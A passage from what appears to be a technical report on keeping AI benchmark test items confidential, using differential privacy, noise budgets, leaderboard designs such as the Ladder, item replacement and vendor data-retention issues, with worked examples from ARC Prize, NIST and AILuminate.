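The table applies this to an attacker who has narrowed one place in the test to two candidates, one that the system passes and one that it fails. An attacker who reads the published score then has an advantage of 0.056 (own calculation). This is twice the figure above, where the alternative to the candidate was an unknown outside item, which would give the same result as the candidate half of the time.

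| Other items the attacker knows | Advantage from an exact score | Advantage with noise for ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.056 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 180 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 190 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 198 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 199 | 1 | 0.39 |

The noise makes almost no difference for an ordinary reader. It matters only against attackers who already have most of the test, and even an attacker who has all the other items stays below the limit of 0.46.

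Some researchers conclude that adding noise is often unnecessary. *Noiseless Database Privacy* (Bhaskar, Bhowmick and colleagues, 2011) keeps the form of the definition of differential privacy but takes the randomness from the attacker's uncertainty about the data. In its simplest example, someone publishes only whether a database of random bits has an odd or even number of ones. Changing one bit always changes the answer, so the release has no finite ε in the ordinary sense. But an attacker who knows none of the bits learns nothing about any single bit. The paper suggests checking for this kind of protection first and adding noise only where it falls short.

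In *Coupled-Worlds Privacy*, Bassily, Groce and colleagues give the example of Facebook publishing the exact average income of its users. To learn one user's income from it, an attacker would need implausibly precise knowledge of millions of others. They prove that, for sums of independent values that are spread widely enough, publishing the exact total keeps each record private, with a δ that shrinks exponentially as the number of unknown records grows. Desfontaines and colleagues reach a similar result for counts, with the example of a national referendum. An attacker who knows 99% of ten million votes is still missing 100,000, and can't use the exact total to learn how one person voted.

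A test has far fewer records than a referendum, but 200 are enough to limit what a single score near 50% reveals about any one item. Against a reader who knows none of the items, an exact score gives ε of about 0.3 with δ = 0.001. If the reader knows 190 of the other items, δ rises to about 0.04 even with ε raised to 1 (own calculation).

High and low pass rates also weaken this protection. Breutigam and Reischuk find that the protection works well unless a property is so rare that only about one record is likely to have it. If a strong system is likely to fail only one of the 200 items, the reader has little uncertainty about the others. A perfect score would rule out candidates just as a perfect category score does.

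An evaluator could also combine the attacker's uncertainty with some added noise. *Towards Extending Noiseless Privacy* (2016) describes a case with between 1,050 and 1,350 records in which much less noise than usual achieves ε = 0.2. The possible reduction in noise is small on a 200-item test with one published score, because the full amount at ε = 1 is only 0.7 points.

Steinke and Ullman object that the attacker may learn more later. In their example, an employer learns that two employees have expensive medical conditions. The number alone doesn't identify anyone, but if the employer later finds out that the number was only one before you were hired, your condition is no longer private. Unlike a medical study that rests on a wrong assumption, a leak can't be retracted.

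Test items are especially likely to become public over time. Suppose an evaluator publishes an exact score for a 200-item test and later releases 180 of the items to show outsiders what the test was like. Anyone who can run the same system on those items can work out its exact score on the 20 that are still secret. If the evaluator had added noise to the published score for ε = 1, the limits on what it reveals about each remaining item would still hold, even if another 19 leaked.

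Protection that depends on what an attacker doesn't know can also disappear when the evaluator publishes a second exact score. Bhaskar and colleagues warn that two carefully chosen queries can destroy it completely, and *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out* (2019) proves that exact counts can together single out a record even if each is safe by a weaker standard. The vendor's two submissions in the previous section are an example.

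Steinke and Ullman recommend using assumptions about the data to predict how accurate a published result will be, rather than how private it is. Our evaluator can assume that its items are a random sample when it judges 0.7 points of noise to be a small loss of accuracy. If that assumption is wrong, the scores may be less informative than it expected, but the noise still protects every item just as well.

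## Keeping the bound over many submissions

An evaluator that publishes a single score needs only 0.7 points of noise to protect every item at ε = 1. Our evaluator publishes 30 scores, and vendors will want to submit new versions. When many results depend on the same items, their privacy losses add up, which is called composition.

The simplest rule is to add the values of ε. If each score has its own independent noise, the probability of a whole table is the product of the probabilities of its scores. Swapping one item changes each probability by a factor of at most e^ε, so it changes the product for 30 scores by a factor of at most e^(30ε). At ε = 1 per score, the total is 30, which is too loose a bound to give useful protection. To keep the total at 1, the evaluator would have to use ε = 1/30 per score, and the Laplace noise on each score would have a standard deviation of 21 points (own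 calculation).

### Adding normal noise instead

Simple addition gives the total loss for the worst case, in which every score leaks as much as it can and always in the attacker's favour. In practice, the noise makes some scores point towards the right answer and others away from it, so the losses partly cancel. This cancellation is easy to calculate when the noise is normal (Gaussian).

Suppose the evaluator adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to each of k scores. Swapping one item moves each true score by at most 1/n. An attacker who knows the direction of every move can add up the scores accordingly. The swap then contributes up to k/n to the total, while the noise contributes √k × σ. Dividing the first by the second gives

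μ = √k / (nσ)

Deciding whether the candidate is in the test is then no easier than deciding which of two normal curves a number came from, when both curves have a standard deviation of 1 and their centres are μ apart. The best cutoff is halfway between the centres, so

advantage ≤ 2Φ(μ/2) − 1

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. At μ = 1, the advantage is at most 38%, and an attack with a 5% false-positive rate catches at most 26% of members. In the terms of the previous section, μ = 1 satisfies the definition at ε = 3 with δ of about 0.0015 (own calculation). The limit still holds if a vendor designs each submission after seeing the earlier noisy scores, because every new score gets fresh noise.

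For 200 items and 30 scores, keeping μ at 1 requires noise of 2.7 points in each score. A vendor could reach the 38% limit by using all 30 submissions to test one candidate item. Each submission would be a system that passes the candidate and fails everything else, so its true score is 0.5 points if the candidate is in the test and zero if it isn't. The noise in the average of the 30 scores is also 0.5 points, so μ is 1.

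The table shows the noise needed to keep μ at 1 (own calculation). The third column combines this noise with the chance variation in which items the evaluator drew, for two systems with a correlation of 0.4.

| Scores published | Noise per score, 200 items | Typical error in the gap between two systems, 200 items | Noise per score, 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.1 points | 4.2 points | 0.2 points |
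| 30 | 2.7 points | 5.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 200 | 7.1 points | 10.7 points | 1.4 points |
| 750 | 13.7 points | 19.7 points | 2.7 points |

Without noise, the error in the gap would be 3.9 points. Thirty scores are therefore still useful for comparing systems, but 750 are not, unless the systems are very far apart. As with a single score, the noise does little to reduce an ordinary reader's advantage, which falls only from 0.15 to 0.12 with 30 independent systems (own calculation).

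### One budget for every vendor

The k in the formula counts every score on the same items, whoever submitted the system. If 30 vendors each submit 25 versions, the public table has 750 scores. An evaluator that set the noise for each vendor's 25 scores separately would add only 2.5 points. For someone who uses the whole table, μ would be 5.5 and the limit on the advantage would be 99% (own calculation).

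Public tables tend to grow as new submissions are tested. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions*, explain that NIST republishes its face recognition reports whenever a new algorithm completes a test, so that readers can compare it with the others. Reprinting an old noisy score causes no further privacy loss. Republishing it with new noise causes as much privacy loss as publishing a new score, because a reader can average the two noisy versions.

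An evaluator can add much less noise if it sends most scores only to the vendor concerned. Suppose each of 30 vendors privately receives 25 scores with 2.5 points of noise, and the evaluator then publishes one new score per vendor with 2.7 points of noise. One vendor's 25 private scores together have μ = 1, and so do the 30 published scores. The combined μ is the square root of the sum of the squares, so for a vendor that sees both sets, μ = √2 and its advantage is at most 52% (own calculation). But if all 30 vendors shared their private scores, the limit would again be about 99%.

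### Why cleverer noise doesn't avoid the cost

No method can, in general, avoid noise that grows with √k. Bun, Ullman and Vadhan (2018) proved this in *Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy*. Their proof uses fingerprinting codes, which Boneh and Shaw invented to protect copyrighted material.

A film distributor can hide a different string of bits, called a codeword, in each customer's copy. If some customers combine their copies to make a pirated one, it must have the same bit as theirs wherever all their copies agree. The distributor can design the codewords so that any pirated copy made under this rule can be traced to at least one of the pirates.

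For a confidential test, each item corresponds to a customer, its row of passes and fails to the codeword, and the published table to the pirated copy. If a system passes every item, its true score is 100%, and any published score within 33 points of that rounds to a pass. If it fails every item, a score that accurate rounds to a fail. Any roughly accurate table therefore follows the pirates' rule, so an attacker can trace it to at least one item in the test, which means the method that produced the table is not differentially private.

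The shortest codes for n customers have about n² bits, ignoring logarithmic factors. A test of n items therefore cannot support many more than n² scores, even if the evaluator tolerates errors of 33 points and has unlimited computing power.

Steinke and Ullman (2015), in *Between Pure and Approximate Differential Privacy*, made the result more precise. They proved that the average error in k scores must be at least on the order of

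√(k log(1/δ)) / (nε)

This grows with k and shrinks with n in the same way as the normal noise above, so a better method could improve only the constant factor. If δ is zero, the error has to grow in proportion to k, so allowing a small δ greatly reduces the noise needed. Steinke and Ullman found a way to reduce the largest error in a table by identifying the few scores with unusually large noise and correcting them. In our table of 30, the largest error is typically about six points (own calculation), but the typical error limits most comparisons.

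The lower bound applies when a system's results can depend on an item in many ways. Bun and colleagues describe more efficient methods for records with few attributes. If every result depended only on an item's subject and length, for example, the evaluator could publish a noisy count for each combination and calculate any number of scores from those counts. But a vendor's system can respond to the exact wording of a question, so an evaluator cannot rely on these methods.

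### Publishing only clear improvements

Since every score adds to the loss, an evaluator could publish fewer of them. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, propose publishing a new score only when it beats the vendor's previous best by more than a fixed step. The evaluator rounds the new score to the nearest step before publishing it. Otherwise it repeats the old one.

The Ladder prevents overfitting, in which a vendor adapts its system to the particular test items and its score stops reflecting its general ability. With steps of size s, the published score can change only about 1/s times, so the vendor learns little however often it submits. Blum and Hardt proved that after k submissions to a test of n items, the error in the published best score is at most on the order of the cube root of log(k)/n. On an ordinary leaderboard, the error can grow with √k. They also ran the Ladder on the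 entries to a Kaggle contest and got almost the same ranking as Kaggle.

But the Ladder does not guarantee protection against membership inference. It adds no noise, so it has the same weakness as rounding. Suppose a test has 200 items, the Ladder uses one-point steps, and a vendor begins with a system that fails every item. With each new submission, the system passes one more candidate item. The published score stays at zero until the system passes a third test item and its true score reaches 1.5%. The vendor then knows that the candidate it has just added is in the test. If its candidates included all 200 test items, it could confirm 50 of them in this way, or nine if the Ladder used ten-point steps (own calculation).

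The Ladder also needs a large test to prevent overfitting reliably. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) estimates that the Ladder needs 1,000 examples for steps of ten points and a million for steps of one point. By the same rule, we calculate that our 200 items would allow steps of about 17 points, which are too coarse to separate leading systems.

Zheng found another weakness. Each account gets its own ladder, so an entrant who opens a new account for each submission faces an ordinary leaderboard. This kind of cheating happens. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* quotes the organisers of ToothFairy2, a contest on dental scans, who counted only each team's latest entry but later found suspiciously identical scores from different accounts.

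Publishing only exact ranks instead of scores does not help either. Zheng describes an attack in which an entrant with two accounts changes one answer at a time and watches which account ranks higher, eventually reaching a perfect score. A vendor with two accounts could check whether a candidate item is in the test by entering two versions of its model that differ only on that item.

### The reusable holdout

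The reusable holdout also publishes fewer confidential test scores, but it uses differential privacy. The evaluator needs a public practice set from the same source as the confidential test. It scores each submission on both sets and adds noise when comparing the two scores. If they are close, it reports only that the practice score is about right. If they differ by more than a noisy threshold, it publishes a noisy score from the confidential test.

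The comparison uses the sparse vector algorithm, which Steinke and Ullman also use to find unusually large errors. The algorithm can report "no large difference" any number of times for a fixed privacy loss, so only the large differences use up much of the privacy budget.

This method's membership guarantee also prevents overfitting, as Hardt and Ullman (2014) explain in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*. If no single item has much effect on the published results, those results can't depend closely on which items the evaluator drew, so a vendor can't use them to adapt to those items. Private methods that run in a reasonable time can answer about n² questions accurately without overfitting, even if each question depends on earlier answers. Hardt and Ullman proved, under a standard assumption in cryptography, that no efficient method can answer many more than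 n³. If one could, an attacker could recover nearly all the hidden records. This limit doesn't apply to the Ladder because it doesn't give a new answer to every question.

The reusable holdout would have limited use on our test. At ε = 1, the largest noise in 750 comparisons would typically be about 13 points, so the evaluator could reliably detect only differences larger than that (own calculation). Vendors would also train on the practice set, which would make their practice scores too high, and each large difference would use more of the budget.

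### Scoring on part of the test

Another option is to score each submission on a new random half of the test. This adds about 3.5 points of luck to each score, which doubles the number of systems that a reader needs for a tracing test (own calculation). But it gives no guarantee against a vendor, who can submit a system that passes only the candidate. Any score above zero then proves that the candidate is in the test. A candidate that is in the test has a 50% chance of being in each random half, so five submissions would expose it 97% of the time (own calculation).

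Scoring each submission on a random half of the items gives a guarantee if the evaluator also adds noise, but it makes the scores less accurate. Each item is used only half the time, but when it is used, it moves the score by a full point, compared with half a point when all 200 items are scored. For one score at ε = 1, the Laplace noise rises from 0.7 points to 0.95, and the error from the choice of items rises from 3.5 points to 5 (own calculation). In return, each submission takes half as much computing.

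With a fixed split like Kaggle's, live scores reveal nothing about the part of the test reserved for the final ranking, whatever an entrant submits. All the leakage falls on the live part, which is smaller than the whole test. If our evaluator used 100 items for 750 live scores, it would need 27 points of noise to protect those items at μ = 1 (own calculation).

### Limiting submissions

NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016, updated April 2025) limits developers to one entry every four months in its two main face recognition tracks and in some image analysis tests. The main tracks compare one photograph with another or search for a face among many. Grother and colleagues say the limit slows developers in tuning their algorithms to the test data and saves computing. NIST also makes extra accounts harder to open by requiring developers to sign an agreement, write from an organisational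 email address and have a genuine web presence.

A limit on submissions gives no membership guarantee on its own. With exact scores, a vendor needs only two submissions to test a candidate, and NIST's limit would make the vendor wait four months between them. NIST also reports error rates for separate population groups and types of image, so a single submission produces many results.

A limit on submissions reduces the noise needed for the guarantee, but the total number of scores still grows. Thirty vendors submitting at NIST's pace would produce 90 scores a year. On our test, the evaluator would need 4.7 points of noise to keep μ at 1 for one year. To use the same items for a little over eight years, it would need to plan for 750 scores and add 13.7 points of noise from the start (own calculation).

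### Replacing items

A new item has no accumulated privacy loss. If our evaluator replaced all 200 items after every 30 scores, it could keep the noise at 2.7 points indefinitely, but it would need 5,000 items for 750 scores. A single test of 1,000 items could support the same 750 scores with the same noise, but every submission would take five times as much computing (own calculation). Replacement also limits the damage if an item leaks in some other way. It does not undo what earlier scores revealed about a retired item, which matters if the item is hazardous.

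Between 2020 and 2024, ARC Prize entrants received roughly 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, which were not replaced. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) warn in *ARC-AGI-2* that entrants could learn about the tasks by watching how their scores changed when they modified their systems. Keeping μ at 1 across all these scores would have required 100 points of noise, equal to the full scale (own calculation).

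The organisers responded in 2025 by introducing new tasks in ARC-AGI-2 and, as *ARC Prize 2024* had proposed, no longer using the same hidden set for live and final scores. In *ARC Prize 2025*, the semi-private set determined the live standings and the private set determined the winners. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* keeps this arrangement for 2026. A single run covers all 240 tasks, but the private scores are not released immediately. They were not yet available for *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), an entrant's paper from November, so it could report only a semi-private score.

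This arrangement prevents entrants from adapting to the private tasks during a contest, but the semi-private set still receives heavy use. *ARC Prize 2025* counts 15,154 entries to that year's contest, more than the total number of scores that had previously worried the organisers. The final scores also reveal some information about the private set. If each of the 1,455 teams received one, protecting the private tasks at μ = 1 would take 32 points of noise (own calculation). Withholding the scores until the end wouldn't stop an attacker who had planned every submission in advance. ARC Prize's requirement that entrants publish their code before they receive official private scores might deter such an attacker, because code written to recognise particular tasks would be hard to disguise.

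For commercial models, ARC Prize Foundation relies on agreements that providers will not retain the test data, and on new versions of the benchmark roughly every year. It also watches the gap between public and semi-private scores, because a narrowing gap may mean that the semi-private tasks have leaked. The latest version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), replaces the puzzles with small interactive games. It has 55 semi-private and 55 fully private games, and the organisers designed its 25 public games to differ from them. This makes the hidden games harder to prepare for, but with only 55 in each set, each game has a larger effect on the score. Protecting a set of 55 over 30 scores at μ = 1 would take 10 points of noise (own calculation).

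Replacement tasks also take effort to produce. For ARC-AGI-2, the organisers tested candidate tasks on 407 people and paid each at least $115 per session. They matched the task sets so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point. Reviewers also looked for pairs of tasks that one program could solve, and removed the overlap. An evaluator replacing its tasks needs a similar check for overlap between new and old ones, because some of what earlier scores revealed about an old task would also apply to a reworded version.

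### Why little overfitting does not prove little leakage

In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) found surprisingly little overfitting across 120 Kaggle contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They compared scores on the part of the test used for live rankings with scores on the part reserved for the final ranking. If entrants had adapted to the live part, they should have scored higher on it.

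Roelofs and colleagues looked most closely at 34 contests scored by accuracy. In the four with the most submissions, the two scores agreed closely. Among the top 10% of entries, the scores deviated in two of those four contests, by only about one percentage point. Five of the 34 contests had larger differences, which they attributed to very small test sets or to a split that was not properly random. They concluded that overfitting had not posed a significant danger in the most popular contests, despite up to 35,000 submissions.

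Those results don't apply to a test of 200 items. The contest with the most submissions had 35,247, but it scored them on 249,344 examples. Noise of less than a tenth of a point would have kept μ at 1 (own calculation). Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for preventing overfitting. They also note that a very small test makes it easier to work out which examples count towards the live score, and one of their outliers had only 90 such examples.

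Little overfitting would not show that the scores revealed little, even on a test of the same size. Overfitting occurs only if entrants use what they learn to raise their scores, and most Kaggle entrants were trying to build good models. A single entrant who recovers every label, as Whitehill did, hardly affects an average over everyone's submissions. A vendor might also not want to raise its score. The two submissions that confirm a candidate differ by only half a point, and neither score overstates what the vendor's system can do.

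Overfitting can also occur without leakage through scores. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct ARC colour names for numbered cells although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The organisers concluded that the model had probably trained on a lot of public ARC data, and that the hidden tasks were similar enough for this to help. Comparing public and hidden scores can therefore miss a leak through published scores or falsely indicate one.

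## What protecting each item leaves exposed

The guarantee applies to two tests that differ in a single item. Much of what an outsider might want to know, such as whether a test contains a certain kind of puzzle or how much of it is about music, depends on many items at once. Noise that hides one item may do little to hide these facts, and it can't erase what an attacker already knows.

### Families of similar items

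Suppose ten of the 200 items in our test are versions of one arithmetic problem about two trains, with different numbers. To remove every trace of that problem, the evaluator would have to swap all ten. Each swap can change the probability of a published result by a factor of up to e^ε, so ten swaps can change it by up to e^(10ε). Dwork and colleagues call this group privacy, where a guarantee of ε for one record becomes gε for a group of g records.

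At ε = 0.5, an attack on a single item has an advantage of at most 24%. For the family of ten, the total ε is 5 and the limit on the advantage is 99%. A vendor can get close to that limit by submitting a system that passes only train problems. The system's true score is 5% if the family is in the test and zero if it isn't, and the noise has a standard deviation of only 1.4 points. If the vendor guesses that the family is present whenever the published score is above 2.5%, its advantage is 92% (own calculation).

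Families also help a reader who submits nothing. With exact scores from 30 independent systems, the tracing test detects about 10% of members at a 5% false-positive rate. If the candidate is one of ten versions that every system treats alike, the shift is ten times as large and the test detects it about 99% of the time. If systems give the same result on any two versions only 80% of the time, the detection rate falls to 80%, and a correlation of 0.4 between systems lowers it to about 27% (own calculation). A vendor that detects a family of problems about trains can train its system on such problems without knowing which numbers the evaluator used.

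Kifer and Machanavajjhala raised the general problem in *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (2011). Saeidian, Oechtering and Skoglund (2025), in *Evaluating Differential Privacy on Correlated Datasets Using Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, repeat one of their examples. Bob's record in a medical database contains a sensitive number, j, and the database happens to contain 10,000 cancer patients for each unit of j. Someone publishes the number of cancer patients after adding noise for ε = 0.1, typically a dozen or so patients. An attacker can divide the published count by 10,000 and round the result to get Bob's number. The noise easily hides the effect of Bob's own record, but the attacker can still infer his number from the other records.

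Saeidian and colleagues proved that, however small ε is, a count with Laplace noise can reveal almost as much about one entry as publishing that entry, if the database is large and its entries are strongly correlated. In their construction, there is a fixed chance that every other entry matches the first, so a published count of zero or below makes it nearly certain that the first entry is zero. When entries are independent, ε does limit what a result reveals about each of them.

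Humphries and colleagues found a similar effect in attacks on trained models. They sorted census records into two clusters, trained a model with differential privacy on records from one, and used the other as non-members. Standard attacks, which had no information about the clusters, achieved a nearly perfect advantage at ε of 1 or more, whereas the limit for independent records at ε = 1 is 0.46. More natural divisions had a weaker effect, but attacks still did better when all the members came from one hospital, or one of two schools, than when the sources were mixed. In the extreme case where all n training records are identical, the guarantee allows a factor of e^(nε).

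An attack in these experiments can succeed by recognising the source of the training data, without detecting any particular record. Humphries and colleagues say this is not a flaw in differential privacy, which limits the effect of one record, because they were measuring something broader. The result still matters to an evaluator whose items all come from one source, such as a single old exam.

### Whether this counts as a failure

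Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal wrote in *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data* that differential privacy assumes records are independent. Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, replied in the comments that it does not. In his view, it conceals the data that comes from each person, but was never claimed to conceal everything that other people's data reveals about them.

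*Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2017) traces the disagreement to a confusion between correlation and causation. In its example, Ada and her son Byron both join a survey about a genetic disease. Changing only Ada's record affects the published result by at most ε. Changing Ada's genes could also change Byron's, and so affect the result through both records, by up to 2ε. Differential privacy limits the effect of each record, whether or not the records are related, but a fact that influences several records can have a larger effect. In our test, the decision to include train problems is such a fact, because it influences ten items.

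McSherry also asks whether Ada would have any right to keep Byron's record out of a survey to protect her own secret. An evaluator avoids that question because it controls all ten train problems and can protect them together. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) describes the simplest way, which is to multiply the sensitivity by the number of related records. For our family of ten at ε = 0.5, this raises the noise on one score from 1.4 points to 14. To publish 30 scores and keep μ at 1 for the family, the evaluator needs 27 points of noise in each, compared with 2.7 when protecting single items (own calculation).

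Liu and colleagues propose adding less noise when records are only partly related. Their method measures how strongly each record depends on the others and sets the noise accordingly. Underestimating the dependence weakens the guarantee, while overestimating it only adds unnecessary noise. This approach is risky for a confidential test because a vendor can build a system that treats all ten train problems alike, even if an evaluator finds that existing systems often pass one and fail another. Only the full factor of ten protects the family against that vendor.

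Avoiding large families reduces the noise an evaluator must add. Using two versions of each problem requires twice as much noise as using one. Extra versions may also add little to the test's accuracy. If all 200 items came from 20 templates and each system performed the same on all ten versions of a template, the choice of templates would cause an error of 11 points in each score, the same as in a test of 20 items (own calculation). The ARC-AGI-2 reviewers therefore also limited what the scores could reveal when they removed tasks that one program could solve, although that was not their stated purpose.

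### Facts about the whole test

Suppose 60 of our 200 items are about music. A vendor submits a system that passes every music question and fails everything else, so its true score is 30%. With noise set for ε = 1, the published score falls between 28% and 32% about 98% of the time (own calculation). The vendor therefore gets a close estimate of the share of music questions from one submission, even though the noise still protects each individual question.

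A reader could estimate this share from the scores of two versions of an ordinary system. Suppose the newer version has had extra training in music, and the reader finds that this raises its pass rate on music questions from 50% to 90% but changes nothing else. If the evaluator publishes scores of 50% and 62%, the 12-point gap suggests that 30% of the test is about music. The estimate is typically off by about five points, mostly because of chance in how the two versions perform on the 60 music questions. The test's overall difficulty is even harder to hide. If the evaluator adds 2.7 points of noise to each of 30 scores, their average has only half a point of noise (own calculation), and a reader can compare that average with the same systems' results on an old public exam.

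Researchers designed differential privacy to allow this kind of learning. Dwork and colleagues describe its goal as ensuring that anyone who learns something about a person from published results could have learned it without that person's data. They don't aim to prevent all learning about a person, which would require publishing nothing. If a medical study shows that smoking causes cancer, anyone can infer that a particular smoker is at higher risk, whether or not that smoker took part.

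*Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, 2021) defended this position in a dispute over the US census. Its ten signatories include everyone who wrote the survey by Dwork and colleagues. It replied to Kenny and colleagues, who had used names and addresses to predict the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina. Their predictions were about as accurate with differentially private census data as with older data, and they concluded that the new system might not protect everyone's privacy. The signatories answered that the predictions rest on a general relationship between names, places and ethnicity. If a voter moves to another part of the country, the prediction can change, although the voter's ethnicity does not. In their view, treating such predictions as a breach would "define science to be a privacy attack".

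That argument works well for a census but less well for a confidential test. A person asked to join a survey decides only whether to contribute one record, so comparing the results with and without that record makes sense. An evaluator decides whether to publish scores that depend on its entire collection, so it needs to know what outsiders would learn from those scores compared with no scores, which differential privacy doesn't measure.

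The link between smoking and cancer exists outside any one study, so researchers could find it in other patients. The share of music questions in our test is a fact about these 200 items and the evaluator's choices, so nobody could learn it by studying another evaluator's test. If the evaluator wants to keep that share secret, publishing it is in effect a breach, even though the share is a general fact in the statistical sense.

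The evaluator could in principle protect larger facts by treating many items as one unit. Tschantz and colleagues point out that papers disagree about what counts as one person's data, and suggest stating exactly what a guarantee covers. The table shows how different choices of unit would affect one score on our test (our calculation).

| What the evaluator wants to hide | Items that differ | Total ε with noise for ε = 1 per item | Noise needed for a total ε of 1 |
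|---|---|---|---|
| One item | 1 | 1 | 0.7 points |
| A family of ten versions | 10 | 10 | 7 points |
| A ten-point change in the share of music | 20 | 20 | 14 points |
| A 60-item music section | 60 | 60 | 42 points |

Fourteen points of noise would hide most differences between leading systems, and 42 points would make the scores almost meaningless, so adding noise is not a practical way to keep the subject of a test secret. Readers may also need to know the subject to interpret the scores, in which case the evaluator gains little by hiding it.

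### What the attacker already believed

Suppose the evaluator thanks a puzzle writer by name and says that it used 30 of the 50 puzzles on the writer's website. Before seeing any scores, a reader can work out that each puzzle has a 60% chance of being in the test. Noise in the scores doesn't lower that figure.

The differential privacy guarantee limits only how far the scores can change a vendor's belief that a puzzle is in the test. With one score at ε = 1 and δ = 0, the odds of membership can rise or fall by a factor of at most 2.7, so a 60% belief can rise to at most 80% or fall to no lower than 36% (own calculation). A vendor can reach the upper limit by submitting a system that passes only that puzzle. If the puzzle is in the test, the system's true score is 0.5%, and half the time the noise leaves the published score at or above 0.5%, which raises the vendor's belief to 80%.

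How much an attacker's belief can rise depends on where it starts. At ε = 1, the largest possible rise is from about 38% to 62%, while a belief of 95% can rise only to 98% (own calculation). Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*, quote critics who argue that people may care more about a small rise when the risk is already high than about a large relative rise when it is low. For test items, the importance of a rise depends on what the attacker plans to do. A vendor that wants to train on likely test questions would probably train on all 50 puzzles anyway, so the scores hardly matter. For someone who would act only if at least 75% sure, the scores could change the decision.

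When δ is above zero, the limit holds only with high probability. Suppose the evaluator publishes 30 scores with enough normally distributed noise to keep μ at 1, and a vendor uses all 30 submissions to check whether one puzzle is in the test. If the puzzle is in the test and the vendor was already 60% confident of that, its confidence would typically rise to 71%, but one time in 20 it would rise to 93% or more (own calculation).

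These limits also hold only if the attacker's uncertainty about each puzzle is independent of the others. Suppose the writer has published only 30 puzzles, and the vendor thinks there is a 60% chance that the evaluator used all of them and a 40% chance that it used none. The vendor submits a system that passes only those 30. Its true score is either 15% or zero, and noise of 0.7 points is too small to hide the difference. After one submission, the vendor's belief about every puzzle goes from 60% to near certainty, well past the 80% limit.

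The guarantee for each puzzle still holds. As *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (2008) explains, it means only that an attacker would draw nearly the same conclusions without that one record. If the evaluator had replaced one of the 30 puzzles before scoring, the true score would have been 14.5% instead of 15%, and the vendor would have been just as sure that the evaluator had used the writer's work.

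An evaluator that wants the 80% limit to apply would therefore have to treat the writer's 30 puzzles as one family, which requires adding 21 points of noise to a single score at ε = 1 (own calculation). Taking only a few puzzles from each writer, or keeping the writers' names secret, would be better.

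## When the questions reach the vendor directly

The limits worked out so far apply when a vendor learns about the questions only through its scores. But most commercial AI systems run on the vendor's own servers, so an evaluator that tests one through the vendor's programming interface, or API, sends the vendor every question in plain text. If all 200 questions are in the vendor's log file, adding 0.7 points of noise to a score does not protect them.

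Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, compare this with the SAT, a US college admissions test. Students see the SAT's questions too, but they can't remember many of them. An API call sends the vendor the full text of a question, which the vendor can store and may later train on, even by accident.

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests whether chatbots give harmful answers to prompts in 12 categories, such as violent crime and self-harm. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the official test has 12,000 hidden prompts per language, 1,000 in each category. Vendors get only an overall grade and a grade for each category, on a five-step scale from Poor to Excellent, with no log of the prompts their system failed. Those 13 grades carry at most about 30 bits of information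 (own calculation). But if the chatbot runs on the vendor's server, MLCommons has to send all 12,000 prompts to that server to work out the grades.

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) lists this exposure among the ways the benchmark could fail. The remedies considered there include asking a vendor's engineers to confirm that they will not record the prompts, and never sending prompts to vendors at all.

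### Promises not to keep the questions

The usual safeguard is an agreement that the vendor will not store the prompts. The ARC Prize Foundation relies on such agreements but accepts that some tasks may leak anyway. It also switches off web search during its tests, because a model's search queries could send part of a hidden task to other websites.

Confidentiality agreements with vendors may well work. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write on behalf of Google DeepMind that they have long kept outside evaluators' prompts confidential. But an evaluator can't check this, because the vendor's servers must have the question in readable form to answer it, and the answer doesn't show whether a copy remains.

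A vendor can also change its retention policy. In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts to its most capable models for at least 30 days, or longer if a safety investigation or the law required it. Customers with zero-retention agreements could keep them only for older models. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic would use the stored data to combat misuse and not to train new models. The same summary describes filters that flag prompts about hacking, biology and chemistry. Questions from a dangerous-capability test could easily look like misuse, so a vendor might keep the most sensitive ones longest.

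CX Today reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Anthropic dropped the requirement less than three months later, after businesses objected. The replacement policy keeps the stored data in cloud systems that the customer controls, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*. But an evaluator that had planned a zero-retention test of the newest models for July would have had to postpone it, test an older model or let Anthropic keep the questions for a month.

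### Bringing the system to the evaluator

The vendor never receives the questions if the evaluator runs the system on its own machines. This is easy when the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because anyone can download them. Truong and colleagues describe how NIST does this with face recognition software, using images that it often keeps secret even after the test is over.

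The evaluator must still make sure the software cannot send the questions back. When ARC Prize Foundation verifies an outside developer's program, it first checks the code for anything that would record sensitive information or contact an unknown service. An evaluator can also run the system on a computer with no network connection.

Developers of leading proprietary models rarely share their weights, which are expensive to produce and could be dangerous if stolen. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's unencrypted weights so that a benchmark could stay secret.

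A secure enclave is meant to solve both problems. It is hardware that runs a computation while hiding its data from the machine's operator.

| Arrangement | Who can read the questions | Who can read the weights | What the evaluator relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
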